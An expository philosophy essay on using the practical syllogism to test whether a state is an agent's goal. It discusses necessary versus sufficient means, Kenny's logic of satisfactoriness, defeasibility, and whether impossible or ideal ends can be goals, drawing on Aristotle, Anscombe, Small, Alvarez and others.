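# When a State Counts as a Goal: The Practical-Syllogism Test and Its Critics

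## What a practical syllogism is and what it can test

A practical syllogism is reasoning that goes from an end, through facts about how to reach it, to an action. Aristotle described such reasoning in the fourth century BC, and the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe revived discussion of it in *Intention* (1957). Philosophers have mostly used it to explain what it is to act for a reason. It can also help to check common claims that a person, animal or machine has a certain goal.

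A goal attribution is a claim that an agent's goal is G. It can be false even if the agent's behaviour brings G about. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle mentions someone who gives a man a draught to save him but kills him, so the death was a result of the act but not its goal. The agent's own word doesn't settle the matter either, since people lie and are sometimes wrong about what they are after. Easy cases need no test. Anscombe thought that one can usually look at a man and say what he is doing, and that he would say much the same himself. But *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, by McGinn, points out that this holds for descriptions like "crossing the road" or "buying a ticket". To learn his purpose in crossing the road, an observer normally needs background knowledge or has to ask.

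The practical syllogism suggests that, in the harder cases, G is the agent's goal only if G can serve as the end in reasoning that leads to what the agent does. We can't apply this condition until we know what role an end plays in such reasoning.

### Deliberation in Aristotle

People deliberate, according to Aristotle, about things that their own efforts can bring about. Nobody deliberates about the solstices, or about droughts, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. Within this range, "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. Each assumes the end and looks for a way to it. If there are several ways, he considers which is easiest and best. If there is only one, he considers how to bring that about, and then how to bring about whatever it requires, and so on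 back until he comes to something he can simply do. (If he comes to something impossible on the way, he gives up the search.)

Aristotle compares deliberation to analyzing a geometrical construction. The geometer starts from the finished figure and works back to a line he already knows how to draw, so the last step he finds is the first one he carries out.

Aristotle works through the medical case in *Metaphysics*. For the patient to be healthy, his body must be in a uniform state, and for that it must be warm. Warmth depends on something already in the physician's power, such as rubbing. Aristotle calls the reasoning from health back to rubbing "thinking", and the treatment, which follows the same steps in reverse, "making".

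A doctor may have to decide whether to treat a particular patient at all, for example when there are more wounded than beds. But he then deliberates with a further end in view, perhaps saving as many people as he can, and he takes that end for granted. So Aristotle's point holds within each stretch of deliberation, where the agent must take some end as fixed while looking for ways to reach it.

The medical example also shows how broad the notion of a means is. Aristotle says that warmth may lead to a part of health or may itself be a part of health. Alvarez (2010), in *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning*, goes further and counts one action as a means to another when it is merely a way of doing it or an instance of it. A means, then, is something the agent can do that brings about the end, helps to bring it about, or amounts to achieving it. An end, or goal, is a state of affairs or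 a doing for the sake of which the agent acts. The definition includes doings because some ends leave no product. In Aristotle's view, good action, unlike making, is its own end.

Aristotle set out such reasoning as premises and a conclusion in *De Motu Animalium*, a short treatise on how animals move. In his example, an agent reasons: I need a covering, and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat; I ought to make what I need, so I make a coat. To have a coat, the agent must first have B, and to have B must first have A, so the agent starts by getting A. Aristotle holds that the conclusion is itself an action, which later philosophers have disputed. He adds that the premises of action are of two kinds, "of the good and of the possible".

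It is not obvious which creatures this account covers. Aristotle says in the *Ethics* that children and the lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose, because choice results from deliberation. Yet his treatise on motion concerns every animal that moves itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium*, its subject is the common mechanism by which cognition moves an animal, human or not, from place to place. So it may be that only adult humans search for means, while something like the order of end and means also applies to children and other animals.

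### Anscombe's layout

Anscombe's best-known example is someone who goes to the market at Hereford, in the west of England, because there are good Jersey cows there. *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small 2022) sets out Anscombe's understanding of the case in a table, given below in slightly simpler words.

| The agent | What | Role |
|---|---|---|
| wants | to buy a Jersey cow | objective |
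| believes | they have good Jersey cows in the Hereford market | premise |
| acts | going to the Hereford market | conclusion |

Only the middle row is a premise. The means-end premise in a practical syllogism states that a certain action would achieve or further the end. Here the belief about the market serves as this premise, together with the obvious fact that one can buy cows at a market by going there.

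Many philosophers would instead make "I want a Jersey cow" the first premise. Anscombe rejected this as "formally misconceived", though Alvarez, who sides with her, admits that people often sum up their reasoning this way.

Part of the reason is that a fact supports an action only given some end. The fact that Hereford has good Jersey cows supports going there if one wants a Jersey. Small observes that the same fact supports staying away if one wants to run the farm into the ground. Wanting a cow is also a fact of this kind, and which action it supports depends on one's aim. Anscombe later gave a more drastic example, which she credited to Anselm Müller. A woman wants to kill her parents, and because she wants this she goes to see a psychiatrist. Her desire to kill them is one of the facts she reasons from, but she acts on those facts because she wants to get rid of the trouble. In Alvarez's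 milder example, a man finds that he wants to eat chocolate all the time, takes this for a symptom, and visits a doctor. In both cases, an observer who heard a sincere "I want ..." and recorded what followed as the goal would be wrong about what the person was aiming at.

Alvarez also argues that the premises of practical reasoning are the agent's reasons for acting, and that reasons are things that favour the action in the agent's eyes. The good I see in an action favours doing it, and is also why I want to do it. The mere fact that I want to do it does not normally favour doing it. On the opposing view, which is at least nominally David Hume's, a man's reason for digging for treasure is that he wants to find treasure and believes that digging is the way to find it.

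Alvarez's argument is less secure than the psychiatrist example. It depends on the claim that people want things because they see some good in them, which many philosophers deny. The psychiatrist example does not depend on that claim. Even someone who keeps "I want" among the premises has to distinguish a want that the agent acts from and a want that the agent merely takes into account, and this distinction is the one that matters for judging goal attributions. Anscombe claims only that the agent must want whatever the starting-point of the reasoning describes, or the reasoning will not lead to any action.

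The conclusion of one piece of reasoning can also be the objective of another. Small's buyer starts from Leominster and finds the main road closed. Going to Hereford, the conclusion of her earlier reasoning, now becomes the objective of her reasoning about routes. The cow is probably not something she wants for its own sake, and may be part of a romantic dream of self-sufficiency. Alvarez says that repeatedly asking "What for?" eventually leads to something like health, pleasure or friendship, where the question stops. A goal attribution can therefore be true at one level and still leave out most of what the agent is trying to achieve.

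Some actions also have hardly any syllogism behind them. If I go skiing because it is healthy and fun, I act for a reason, but on Alvarez's account I have not calculated how to get anything. If my doctor recommends relaxing activities to lower my blood pressure, and I go skiing because I find it relaxing, I have calculated how to get something I want. Anscombe took it as the mark of practical reasoning that the thing wanted lies at a distance from the immediate action, so a test built on practical reasoning can show little about actions where there is no such distance.

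### An order in the action, not a train of thought

In section 42 of *Intention*, Anscombe says that people would very rarely go through all the steps in Aristotle's examples, and that his account would in general be "quite absurd" as a description of actual mental processes. She finds the account interesting because "it describes an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions".

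Anscombe had already found this order by another route, with her example of a man at a pump. He is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping, pumping because he is filling a house's cistern with poisoned water, and filling the cistern because he is poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe counts this as one action with four descriptions, each related to the next as means to end. An observer can draw out the descriptions by repeatedly asking "Why?", beginning with the arm movement. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe's book, that the answers come in the reverse of the order in which an agent would reason from the end to the means.

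The "Why?" must be a request for a reason. Suppose someone knocks a cup off a table because he saw a face at the window and jumped. He knows why it happened without observing himself, and he can say so, but his answer gives what Anscombe calls a mental cause, and he was not trying to achieve anything by knocking the cup off.

Aristotle himself noticed that people skip steps. Someone who reasons that walking is good for a man, for example, does not dwell on the premise "I am a man". Small adds that even when people do deliberate, their thoughts may not follow the order of the written syllogism. A man who eats tripe for his health may have started by noticing the tripe in front of him.

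Someone judging a goal attribution therefore does not have to find a train of thought in which G came first, but it is less clear what he does have to find. McGinn, following a reading by Rachael Wiseman, stresses Anscombe's remark that the order belongs to "a form of description of events". On this reading, looking for an inner state that the word "intention" names is a tempting mistake. Small instead emphasises that the man at the pump knows what he is doing, and how and why, without watching himself, so the reconstructed syllogism represents something he really did think, even if it never ran through his mind. If a form of description were enough, a great many things might qualify as having goals, since observers can describe a great many things in terms of means and ends. Far fewer will qualify if the agent must also know the order. Anscombe held both that the order is a form of description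 and that the agent knows it, because she was writing about human beings, in whom the two go together.

### States and policies

The word "state" has two senses here that are easy to confuse. One is the state of affairs the agent aims at, such as the buyer's owning a Jersey cow. The other is the state of the agent in virtue of which it has that aim, such as her wanting the cow or being set on getting it. Small similarly distinguishes what someone intends from the intending of it. Two farmers can intend the same thing, but each has her own intending. Anyone persuaded by Wiseman's reading should take the second sense to cover any facts about the agent that make the attribution true, whether or not these include a separate item in the mind.

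No state of affairs is a goal by itself. Small discusses an example of Anscombe's in which plants will take up certain substances if these are in the soil, and will then grow spectacularly. A gardener who wants spectacular growth can reason from these facts to putting the substances in the soil. A scientist who finds the substances already there can reason from the same facts to a prediction of spectacular growth. Both have the growth in mind and rely on the same connections, but it is a goal only for the gardener. Thompson reports a similar contrast of Anscombe's between a shopper with a list and a detective who follows the shopper and writes down what goes into the basket. If the basket doesn't match the list, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. An agent treats an end as the shopper treats the list, by acting to make things match it.

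This is a reason to look at what an agent does across a range of situations, not just at a single action. A policy is a rule, explicit or not, that determines what an agent does in each situation it may meet. An end constrains policy if it rules out some policies the agent could otherwise follow.

A very small case shows what this involves. Say there are two situations, in that Hereford either has Jersey cows today or has none, and the buyer knows which. She can go or stay at home. That makes four policies:

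- go in either case;
- go only if there are cows;
- go only if there are none;
- stay at home in either case.

If Hereford is the only place to get a Jersey, and today the only chance, the end of buying one rules out staying away when there are Jerseys there. It does not decide between going only when there are Jerseys and going regardless. Going when there are none wastes a morning, but only another end, such as saving time, rules it out. If a neighbour is also selling a Jersey, the end no longer rules out staying away from Hereford, though it still rules out doing nothing about either cow. An end can therefore constrain what an agent does without determining it. Anscombe thought that people pursuing an objective have, by far most often, several suitable means to choose from, and that the end does not settle which one they take.

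### The five questions

Under the practical-syllogism test, a state counts as an agent's goal if it can serve as the end in a practical syllogism that leads to the agent's actions. No single author proposed the test under this name. The name covers requirements that different people set for different purposes, and these can be reduced to five questions.

1. Is the end possible and definite enough? This is Aristotle's requirement in the first place. Wish may reach for the impossible, but choice cannot, and deliberation stops when it meets an impossibility. The demand for definiteness owes more to Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science who criticised scientific aims that nobody could state clearly.
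2. Can we tell which means achieve it? Without a means-end premise there is no path from the end to any action. Immanuel Kant tied willing an end to willing the indispensable means in one's power, and Laudan objected to aims whose achievement nobody could recognise.
3. Does it rule anything out? Michael Bratman, who studied the part that plans play in ordinary reasoning, argued that a settled intention screens out options incompatible with it.
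4. Must it look good to the agent? Anscombe held that whatever a person wants, the person conceives as good in some way, and she took this from Aristotle, for whom the object of wish is either the good or what appears so.
5. Is it the agent's own goal or only the observer's description? Here the second sense of "state" comes in. The question arises from Anscombe's insistence that the agent knows the order in the action, and philosophers who write about animals and machines have made it harder.

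The questions about whether the end is possible, what means would achieve it and what it rules out concern the state of affairs and the agent's abilities. The questions about whether the end looks good to the agent and whether it is the agent's own concern the agent. A proposed goal may do well on one group of questions and badly on the other. For example, spectacular plant growth is possible, has known means and rules out some ways of treating the soil, but it is not a goal of a scientist who merely predicts it.

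These philosophers would also object to some of one another's questions. Aristotle says that people deliberate about matters whose outcome is unclear, so he would presumably reject any version of the question about means that required certainty. David Velleman, who has argued at length against the claim that agents act only for what seems good to them, would drop the fourth question. Daniel Dennett would object to the wording of the fifth. In his view, to have goals is to behave in ways that an observer can reliably predict by attributing those goals, so "the agent's own" and "the observer's description" are not competing alternatives, as the wording implies.

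## Setting out the steps from the end to the action

Before asking the five questions about a claimed goal, an observer has to write out the syllogism in which that goal would be the end. The end goes at the top, as the objective and not as a premise beginning "I want". The facts about means go below it, followed by whatever the agent does. The observer has to choose whether to describe the action in the means-end premise as the only way to the end or just one way. The observer also has to choose whether the last line should be an action, an intention or a belief, which philosophers disagree about.

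### Necessary and sufficient means

The Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright, who wrote an influential paper on practical inference in 1963, used the example of a man who wants to make a hut habitable. The hut will not become habitable unless he heats it, so he must heat it. Heating is a necessary means, because the end will not come about without it. A sufficient means is an action that will bring about the end, whether or not something else would too.

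In Anscombe's example of a sufficient means, a man reasons that men over 60 benefit from Vitamin X, that pigs' tripes contain a lot of it, that he is over 60, and that the dish in front of him is pigs' tripes. So he takes some. If his end is to get some Vitamin X, eating the tripes will achieve it, but so would a pill.

| | Necessary means | Sufficient means |
|---|---|---|
| End | *p*: the hut becomes habitable | *p*: he gets some Vitamin X |
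| Premise | if *p* then *q*: it becomes habitable only if he heats it | if *r* then *p*: if he eats the tripes, he gets some Vitamin X |
| Action | *q*: he heats the hut | *r*: he eats the tripes |

The hut example fits a rule of ordinary logic called modus ponens, which lets us infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q". The tripes example doesn't, because nothing about r follows from "if r then p" and "p". (Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, since a pipe may have burst.) The man's premises prove only that the dish contains a kind of food that is good for him, and Anscombe says that "no one could be tempted" to think they prove that he will eat it.

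Many philosophers have therefore accepted as valid only the pattern with a necessary means. Joseph Raz defends this strictness by arguing that anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses its conclusion shows some defect. A man who accepts the premises for eating the tripes but leaves them because he took a pill this morning shows no defect, so by this standard the argument for eating them is not valid.

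But people constantly take means that are merely sufficient, as Small observes. I'm hungry, so I eat a sandwich, though I could have eaten something else. Alvarez calls the accounts of von Wright and the British philosopher John Broome "hopelessly restricted", because at best they work only for necessary means. Under a test with the same restriction, most real goals wouldn't count as goals. For example, the man wouldn't count as eating the tripes to get Vitamin X, because a pill would have done as well.

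A defender of the strict view might redescribe the end. On this defense, the man must have had some reason to eat tripes instead of taking a pill, perhaps that he enjoys tripes more. His end was then to get Vitamin X as enjoyably as possible, and the tripes were the only means to that. Small grants that there may be such cases, but the man may also have picked the tripes for no particular reason. Even if he picked them because they were more enjoyable, it doesn't follow that he had been aiming at the greatest enjoyment all along. He could have taken the pill, which is quicker, without giving up any end he had.

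Small also warns that talk of the "best" means can become empty, since often the only evidence that the agent thought a means was best is that the agent took it. This is a serious problem for judging goal attributions, because an observer who can invent a new end to fit every choice will never find a choice that counts against the attribution.

Small argues that the redescription is mistaken anyway, because sufficiency is central to what a means is. I can't drive to work without turning on the engine, but turning it on is pointless if the garage door won't open. So a necessary step is a means only if it belongs to a set of steps that together suffice for the end.

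Even requiring an action to be sufficient for the end can be too strict. Hughes, Kroes and Zwart (2007), in *A semantics for means-end relations*, add the category of weakly sufficient means, which are actions that may bring about the end. In their example, a race starter has a pistol that sometimes misfires. He cannot guarantee that the race will start, but he still has a good reason to pull the trigger. The premise to look for is therefore that the action will or may achieve the end, alone or with other steps, whether or not it is the only way to do so.

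### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

In 1966 the British philosopher Anthony Kenny tried to provide rules for reasoning to a sufficient means. His logic was meant to ensure that we never pass from a plan that will satisfy our desires to one that won't, just as ordinary logic ensures that we never pass from true statements to a false one. He called the property his logic was meant to preserve "satisfactoriness".

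The ends and plans in this logic are "fiats", which describe how things are to be rather than how they are. Anscombe writes "p!" for the fiat that p is to be the case. Kenny's rule reverses ordinary logic, so a plan follows from an end if carrying out the plan, together with the facts, entails the end. The tripes example then goes like this.

1. The end is "I get some Vitamin X!"
2. The relevant fact is that this dish contains Vitamin X.
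3. The plan under consideration is "I eat some of this!"
4. Suppose I carry out the plan. I eat some of this, and this contains Vitamin X, so by ordinary logic I get some Vitamin X.
5. The plan and the fact together entail the end, so I may pass from the end to the plan.

"I take a pill!" passes the same check if the pill contains the vitamin. So does any other sufficient means, even if I can't do both. Alvarez quotes Peter Geach, another British philosopher, who saw this as a mark of practical reasoning. The same premises can equally justify two incompatible ways of getting what we want, but not two incompatible beliefs.

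Anscombe had three objections. One was that Kenny's logic "curiously and comically excludes" reasoning to a means that is only necessary. That I turn the engine on doesn't entail that I drive to work, so "I turn the engine on!" does not follow from "I drive to work!" Kenny replied that this is as it should be, since a plan that consists only of turning the engine on won't get anybody to work. Still, a driver does have to turn it on, as a separate thing to do. Small suggests that we may derive a necessary step provided that we also derive the other steps that are needed to make up a sufficient means. (An agent may take the step before knowing what the others are, if she can reasonably expect to find them.)

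This repair also removes a fault in the modus ponens pattern. The premise "if I drive to work, my tyres wear down" is true, so modus ponens takes us from the end of driving to work to wearing down the tyres, as though that were something to set about doing. Worn tyres are a necessary condition of that end coming about, but not a necessary means to it, because nobody gets to work by means of worn tyres. An observer who confuses the two will mistake side effects for things the agent was trying to do.

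Anscombe's second objection is more damaging. "P and q" entails "p", so in Kenny's logic the end "p!" allows the plan "p and q!" for any q. Suppose my end is to get a wine stain out of a shirt. I may then pass from "the stain is gone!" to "the stain is gone and the kitchen is flooded!", because the plan completely achieves the stated end. The inference would still be allowed if we replaced the flood with something much worse.

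Kenny had anticipated a version of this complaint. If I don't want a flood, he answered, then my ends should include keeping the kitchen dry, and the plan does not follow from that longer list. His logic also permits plans but never requires them. The reply is correct, but it protects me only against harms I have thought to list. When we attribute a goal to an agent, we usually name one end. Most of the agent's other ends are things that neither the agent nor the observer would mention until something threatened them.

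Anscombe's complaint also applies to harmless additions. If I clean the shirt and hum a tune, the humming does no harm, but it doesn't help remove the stain. Anthony Price, who has written a book on practical reasoning, says that an agent cannot add a second action for the sake of the first unless it brings the agent closer to doing the first. Small concludes that satisfactoriness is only part of what makes reasoning practical, and that the reasoning must also lead to actions that contribute to the end.

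Without the requirement that every step contribute to the end, the test would hardly distinguish goals from other outcomes. The plan of removing the stain and flooding the kitchen follows from the end of having a clean shirt, but also from the end of having a flooded kitchen. If I carried it out, both states would pass as my goal, and each would seem to explain everything I did. With the requirement, the end of having a clean shirt explains the washing but not the flood. The observer then has to look for another end or an accidental cause, such as a tap I forgot to turn off.

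The third objection was that a special logic is superfluous. As with the gardener and the scientist, the same facts and logical relations serve for planning and for predicting. Small compares giving the practical use its own logic to claiming that the road from Thebes to Athens is a different road from the one from Athens to Thebes. Kenny had come to agree by 1989, when he wrote that the same logic serves both kinds of reasoning and only the patterns of inference differ. Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, likewise holds that the deductive part of practical reasoning needs only the standard principles. The test does not depend on this dispute, since an observer can check by ordinary logic whether an action would achieve the end, and then has to ask whether the agent acted for that reason.

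### Why a good syllogism can fail

A piece of reasoning is defeasible if further true premises can spoil it without showing that any of the original premises was false. Deduction isn't like this. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else we find out about him. Practical reasoning is different, as the stained shirt shows:

- End: to get the stain out of the shirt.
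- Premise: bleach will get it out.
- Action: putting bleach on the shirt.

If the shirt is also dark blue, bleach will still get the stain out, so the premise remains true, but using bleach is no longer a good idea. The requirement that every step contribute to the end rules out the flood, which was an extra I could leave out of the plan, but not the bleach, which removes the colour and the stain together. If I then learn that the shirt is going to be a painting rag, bleach is fine again.

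Small lists several facts that could likewise stop the man from eating the tripes. He may be a vegetarian or full, tripes are high in cholesterol, and these may belong to somebody else.

An additional fact can also defeat the end that the reasoning started from. Hughes and colleagues describe a suitor who reasons that if he had money, the woman he loves might agree to marry him, and that robbing her would get him money. He concludes that if he robbed her, she might agree to marry him. Each premise is reasonable on its own, but the robbery would also make her hate him, and she wouldn't marry a man she hated. Hughes and colleagues therefore read the first premise as a claim about normal cases, which don't include those in which he got the money by robbing her. If it covered every case in which he had money, it would contradict the fact that she wouldn't marry him if he robbed her.

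Suppose an observer claims that I want to get a stain out of my blue shirt, then sees me leave the bleach in the cupboard. This is very weak evidence against the claim, because I may also want to keep the shirt blue. It would be stronger evidence if I had a colour-safe stain remover, plenty of time and no objection to using it, and still did nothing. So an agent's failure to use a means to a goal is evidence that it lacks the goal only to the extent that we can rule out other goals that would explain the failure.

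### Action, intention or belief

Aristotle and Anscombe hold that practical reasoning concludes in an action, while Broome and Sarah Paul think it concludes in an intention. In a passage that Alvarez quotes, Broome argues that a physical action requires physical ability as well as reasoning, and that "intending to act is as close to acting as reasoning alone can get us". Raz holds that practical reasoning is ordinary reasoning about a practical subject, and that it concludes in a belief about what one ought to do.

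Part of the disagreement may be about what "reasoning" refers to. In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, Broome uses the word for a mental process and deals only with conscious ones. We naturally expect a mental process to end in a state of mind. Anscombe was describing an order in the action itself, which is there even if no such process took place, so she just as naturally treats the action as part of that order.

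The main argument against Aristotle and Anscombe is that someone can finish reasoning about what to do and then be unable to act. Suppose a man decides to get out of bed and then discovers that he is paralysed. He seems to have finished his reasoning before the discovery, so the action can't have been its conclusion. Alvarez replies that this argument is most convincing when the action lies in the future. She accepts that the conclusion may then be a decision, which the later action carries out. When the time to act is now, she argues, deciding consists in acting, so there need not be a separate decision. On her view the paralysed man's reasoning was never complete. She adds that even a decision about a later action is connected to that action, because if someone says he has decided to do something and then doesn't do it, although nothing stops him and he hasn't changed his mind, we begin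 to doubt that he had decided.

Alvarez also argues that the conclusion is not a belief. A person can conclude that he ought to do something and still not decide or intend to do it, so reasoning that stopped there would not be practical. The premises also seldom imply that he ought to take one particular means. For example, if walking to work is more relaxing, cycling is faster, and both are equally cheap and healthy, the premises support either option but don't imply that he ought to choose one over the other.

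When an agent can act freely, all three views usually lead to the same conclusion about whether she has a claimed goal. They lead to different conclusions when something prevents her from acting. For example, a woman might work out that she must leave the house by noon to catch a train, then find that the front door has jammed.

If the conclusion has to be an action, her reasoning about leaving by noon has no conclusion, and by itself it cannot show that catching the train is her goal. She may still do other things for the sake of that end, such as pulling at the handle or phoning a locksmith, and each can be the last line of a syllogism. If she can do nothing, there is no action to test, and we should say that the test gives no result, since it would be absurd to conclude that she no longer has the goal because the door is stuck.

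If the conclusion is an intention, she can pass the test without having moved. But the observer then needs evidence of the intention that doesn't depend on her leaving, such as her having packed a bag or asked a friend to meet the train.

If the conclusion is a belief, the test is too generous, because believing that one ought to pursue an end is different from pursuing it. She passes because she believes that she ought to leave by noon. But her brother also passes, because he believes that he ought to catch the same train, even though he stays in bed when nothing prevents him from going.

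The action view and the intention view are closer than they first seem. On either view, Alvarez's remark about decisions suggests asking what the woman would do if the door opened. Catching the train is still her goal if she would run for the station, but probably not if she would go back to bed. As first stated, the test is whether the syllogism leads to the agent's actions. When something prevents the agent from acting, the test has to be whether the syllogism would lead to action if the obstacle were gone.

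### Is a means-end premise an ordinary fact?

The formal semantics of Hughes and colleagues, a set of exact definitions for statements about means, shows what an observer would check if looking at the world alone were enough to test the means-end premise. They use a logic that computer scientists developed for reasoning about what programs do. A model consists of possible states of the world, and an action leads from each state to a set of possible outcomes, which is empty if nobody can perform the action in that state. Three definitions apply to an action α and an end φ in a given state.

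- α is weakly sufficient for φ if φ holds in at least one possible outcome of α. In symbols, this is ⟨α⟩φ.
- α is sufficient for φ if φ holds in every possible outcome of α, and α is possible. In symbols, this is [α]φ ∧ ⟨α⟩⊤. Without the second part, an impossible action would count as a sufficient means to everything, since it has no outcomes in which the end could fail.
- α is necessary for φ if φ is attainable and every weakly sufficient way of attaining it involves doing α at some point.

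Suppose the race has not begun and the starter's pistol is empty. Loading the pistol and then firing it is weakly sufficient for starting the race, but not sufficient, because the pistol may misfire. It is also necessary, because in this model there is no other way to start the race. The starter may still do other things between loading and firing.

These definitions don't depend on what the starter thinks about the race, but they are too broad. They count firing the pistol as a sufficient means to making one plus one equal two, which is true whatever he does. Hughes and colleagues show that it isn't enough to add the requirement that some other action might have failed to bring about the end. Suppose that, shortly before dawn, flicking a light switch thirty times takes until sunrise and flicking it once does not. The thirty flicks would then count as a means to the sun's being up. They suspect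 that the comparison should be with an action that takes about as long, but they leave the problem open.

Small denies that the premises of practical reasoning are facts of this neutral kind. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anton Ford, someone knows that cutting the wire between the detonator and the explosive would disarm a bomb but can't tell which wire that is. The information is true, but the person can't yet use it. According to Small, the person needs to know that *he* can disarm the bomb by cutting *this* wire, which requires being able to recognise the wire and cut it. Small also claims that "I can do B by doing A" is true only if I think so, because doing B *by means of* A involves acting on the knowledge that A is a way to do it. He accepts that thinking so doesn't make it true, since I can get bread by crossing the street only if the bakery is on the other side.

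The bomb example supports the part of Small's view that is most useful for judging goals, which is that the observer has to write the syllogism with premises the agent could act on, not with whatever a well-informed bystander knows. For the same reason, a false premise doesn't disqualify a goal. If the tripes contained no Vitamin X, the man was still trying to get some, though he failed. Small's stronger claim, that the truth of the premise depends on the agent's thinking it, is more controversial, and an observer doesn't need it.

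O'Connell (2024), in *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, makes the premise depend on the agent in another way. On his view, the Practical Conception, an agent's reasons for acting directly determine the content of thoughts about means, and these reasons include an understanding of some final end as good in itself. He contrasts this with the usual assumption, the Theoretical Conception, that the truth of such thoughts does not depend on how the agent thinks of the end's worth. Agents could then work out the correct means to their ends without considering why those ends are worth pursuing. O'Connell argues that the Theoretical Conception leaves us unable to explain how agents identify means at all.

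Suppose, for example, that I want to give a friend dinner and could heat up a ready meal. Whether that would be a means to my end seems to depend on why I want to give him dinner. It would do if the point is that he shouldn't go hungry, but perhaps not if it is to take some trouble over him.

A defender of the Theoretical Conception can answer that these are two different ends, and that once I say which one I mean, the facts about ready meals settle the matter. For this answer to work in general, we must be able to describe an end fully enough in advance that we don't need to consult its point again. That is easy for getting some Vitamin X but much harder for being a good host.

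Under the Theoretical Conception, an observer who has the right description of my end can judge whether heating a ready meal would achieve it without knowing what I value about that end. If O'Connell is right, the observer must first understand what good I see in giving my friend dinner. The question about means would then be inseparable from the question of whether the end must look good to the agent, and it would be hard to attribute thoughts about means, in O'Connell's sense, to a creature with no idea of anything being good.

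## Is the end possible and definite enough?

An end can start practical reasoning only if the agent thinks it can be reached and has some idea of what that would involve. Applied strictly, these requirements would exclude far too much. People who strive for perfect justice without thinking it can be reached would not have it as a goal. Nor would happiness be a goal for almost anyone who wants it, since hardly anyone could say precisely enough what it means. Anyone using the test therefore has to decide how strictly to apply the requirements.

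### Wishing and choosing

Aristotle says that we can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, but that anyone who claimed to choose them would seem silly. We can also wish for possible things that don't depend on us, such as a particular athlete's victory. He thinks we choose only what we believe our own efforts could bring about. A spectator who longs for a runner to win therefore doesn't have the victory as a goal, though he would if he started bribing the other runners.

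Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* counts what our friends can bring about for us as possible, in a sense, through our own efforts, because the initiative comes from us. I can't carry a piano upstairs alone, but getting it upstairs can still be my goal if I have three friends to ask.

Aristotle's word "think" matters because the agent has to believe the end is possible, whether or not it is. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, which means constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with only a ruler and compasses. In 1882, two centuries after his death, Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a result that implies nobody can do this. Hobbes was still trying to do it, and an observer who knows it is impossible has no reason to deny that it was his goal.

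The agent doesn't have to think success likely, either. Like the race starter with his unreliable pistol, a prisoner with one chance in a thousand of escaping may have a good reason to try the door. But if the prisoner is certain that nothing he does could get him out, he has no action to put in the means-end premise.

Suppose a woman says she wants to live forever, and she runs every morning and eats well. If she accepts that everyone dies, she can think of running as a way to live longer but not as a way to live forever, so a long life is the goal to attribute to her. Her own beliefs require this change, and further evidence could show that it was wrong, so it differs from the suspicious practice of inventing a new end to fit whatever the agent does. If she came to believe that freezing her body might allow doctors to revive her again and again, and she then spent her savings on it, we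 would have to take her original words more seriously.

### Aiming at the unattainable

Larry Laudan thought it irrational to pursue a goal that logic or the laws of nature rule out, which was one kind of goal he called utopian. Cíntora, in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, defends such goals. His main example is Socrates, who could have escaped from prison but stayed and died. On the usual reading, he stayed because he wanted to be true to himself and to his sense of justice. Complete integrity would require complete self-knowledge, which Cíntora thinks no human being can have. Yet few people consider Socrates irrational for aiming at it.

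Some of Cíntora's examples don't need this defence. He says Laudan would have to call a Soviet dissident of the 1950s irrational, because the dissident's chance of winning political freedom was extremely low. But political freedom in the Soviet Union didn't contradict any law of logic or nature. Cíntora complains that Laudan fails to distinguish very difficult goals from impossible ones, but the definition he quotes from Laudan covers only impossible goals. The dissident could reason from the end of a freer country to printing a leaflet, if he thought the leaflet might help.

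Complete self-knowledge is a harder case, since the person who strives for it may well know that she won't get it. Cíntora argues that she should aim at it anyway, because there is no convincing way to say in advance how far short of the ideal would be good enough. If she aimed only to know her own motives fairly well, the aim would lose its appeal, and she couldn't say why she hadn't aimed a little higher.

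This argument is most plausible when we can tell what would bring us closer to the ideal. If the ideal is self-knowledge, for example, I know myself a little better each time I discover that I have been deceiving myself about something, so I can reason from the ideal to examining my motives again. But when an ideal consists of several conditions, meeting one more of them may not bring us closer to what made the ideal attractive.

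The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956) that if one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the remaining conditions is in general no longer the best policy, even if all of them can still be met.

Suppose it costs a factory £2 to make a tin of paint, and making it does £7 of damage to the neighbours. Five people want one tin each, and they would pay at most £12, £10, £8, £6 and £4. A tin is worth making only if its buyer values it at more than £9, the cost of making it plus the damage. So the ideal number is two, with a total net benefit of £3 + £1 = £4.

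This result would follow if sellers competed, which would push the price down to what a tin costs them, and if they also paid the neighbours for the damage, which would make that cost £9. Only the first two people will buy at £9. If no court can make sellers pay, competition lowers the price to £2 and all five people buy, for a net benefit of 3 + 1 − 1 − 3 − 5 = −£5. A single seller would instead charge the most profitable price, £8, and sell three tins, for a net benefit of 3 + 1 − 1 = £3.

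| | Sellers pay for the damage | Sellers don't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Competing sellers | 2 tins, net benefit £4 | 5 tins, net loss £5 |
| One seller | 1 tin, net benefit £3 | 3 tins, net benefit £3 |

Introducing competition is an improvement if sellers pay for the damage. If they don't, the town meets neither condition of the ideal while it has a single seller, and it would lose £8 by meeting one of them.

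A reformer who reasons "the ideal market is competitive, so let us break up the monopoly" is therefore relying on a premise that may be false. He still has a goal, but the fact that an action is part of the ideal doesn't show that it is a means to anything he can achieve. To decide what to do, he has to ask what was good about the ideal (here, the total benefit) and which available option provides the most of it. He then has an end that is possible.

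Lipsey and Lancaster's theory implies that we can't assume a step towards an ideal is an improvement, but it doesn't show that such steps always backfire. Exposing one more self-deception usually helps, though there may be exceptions, such as when a timid man sees through his own bravado before he has anything to replace it with.

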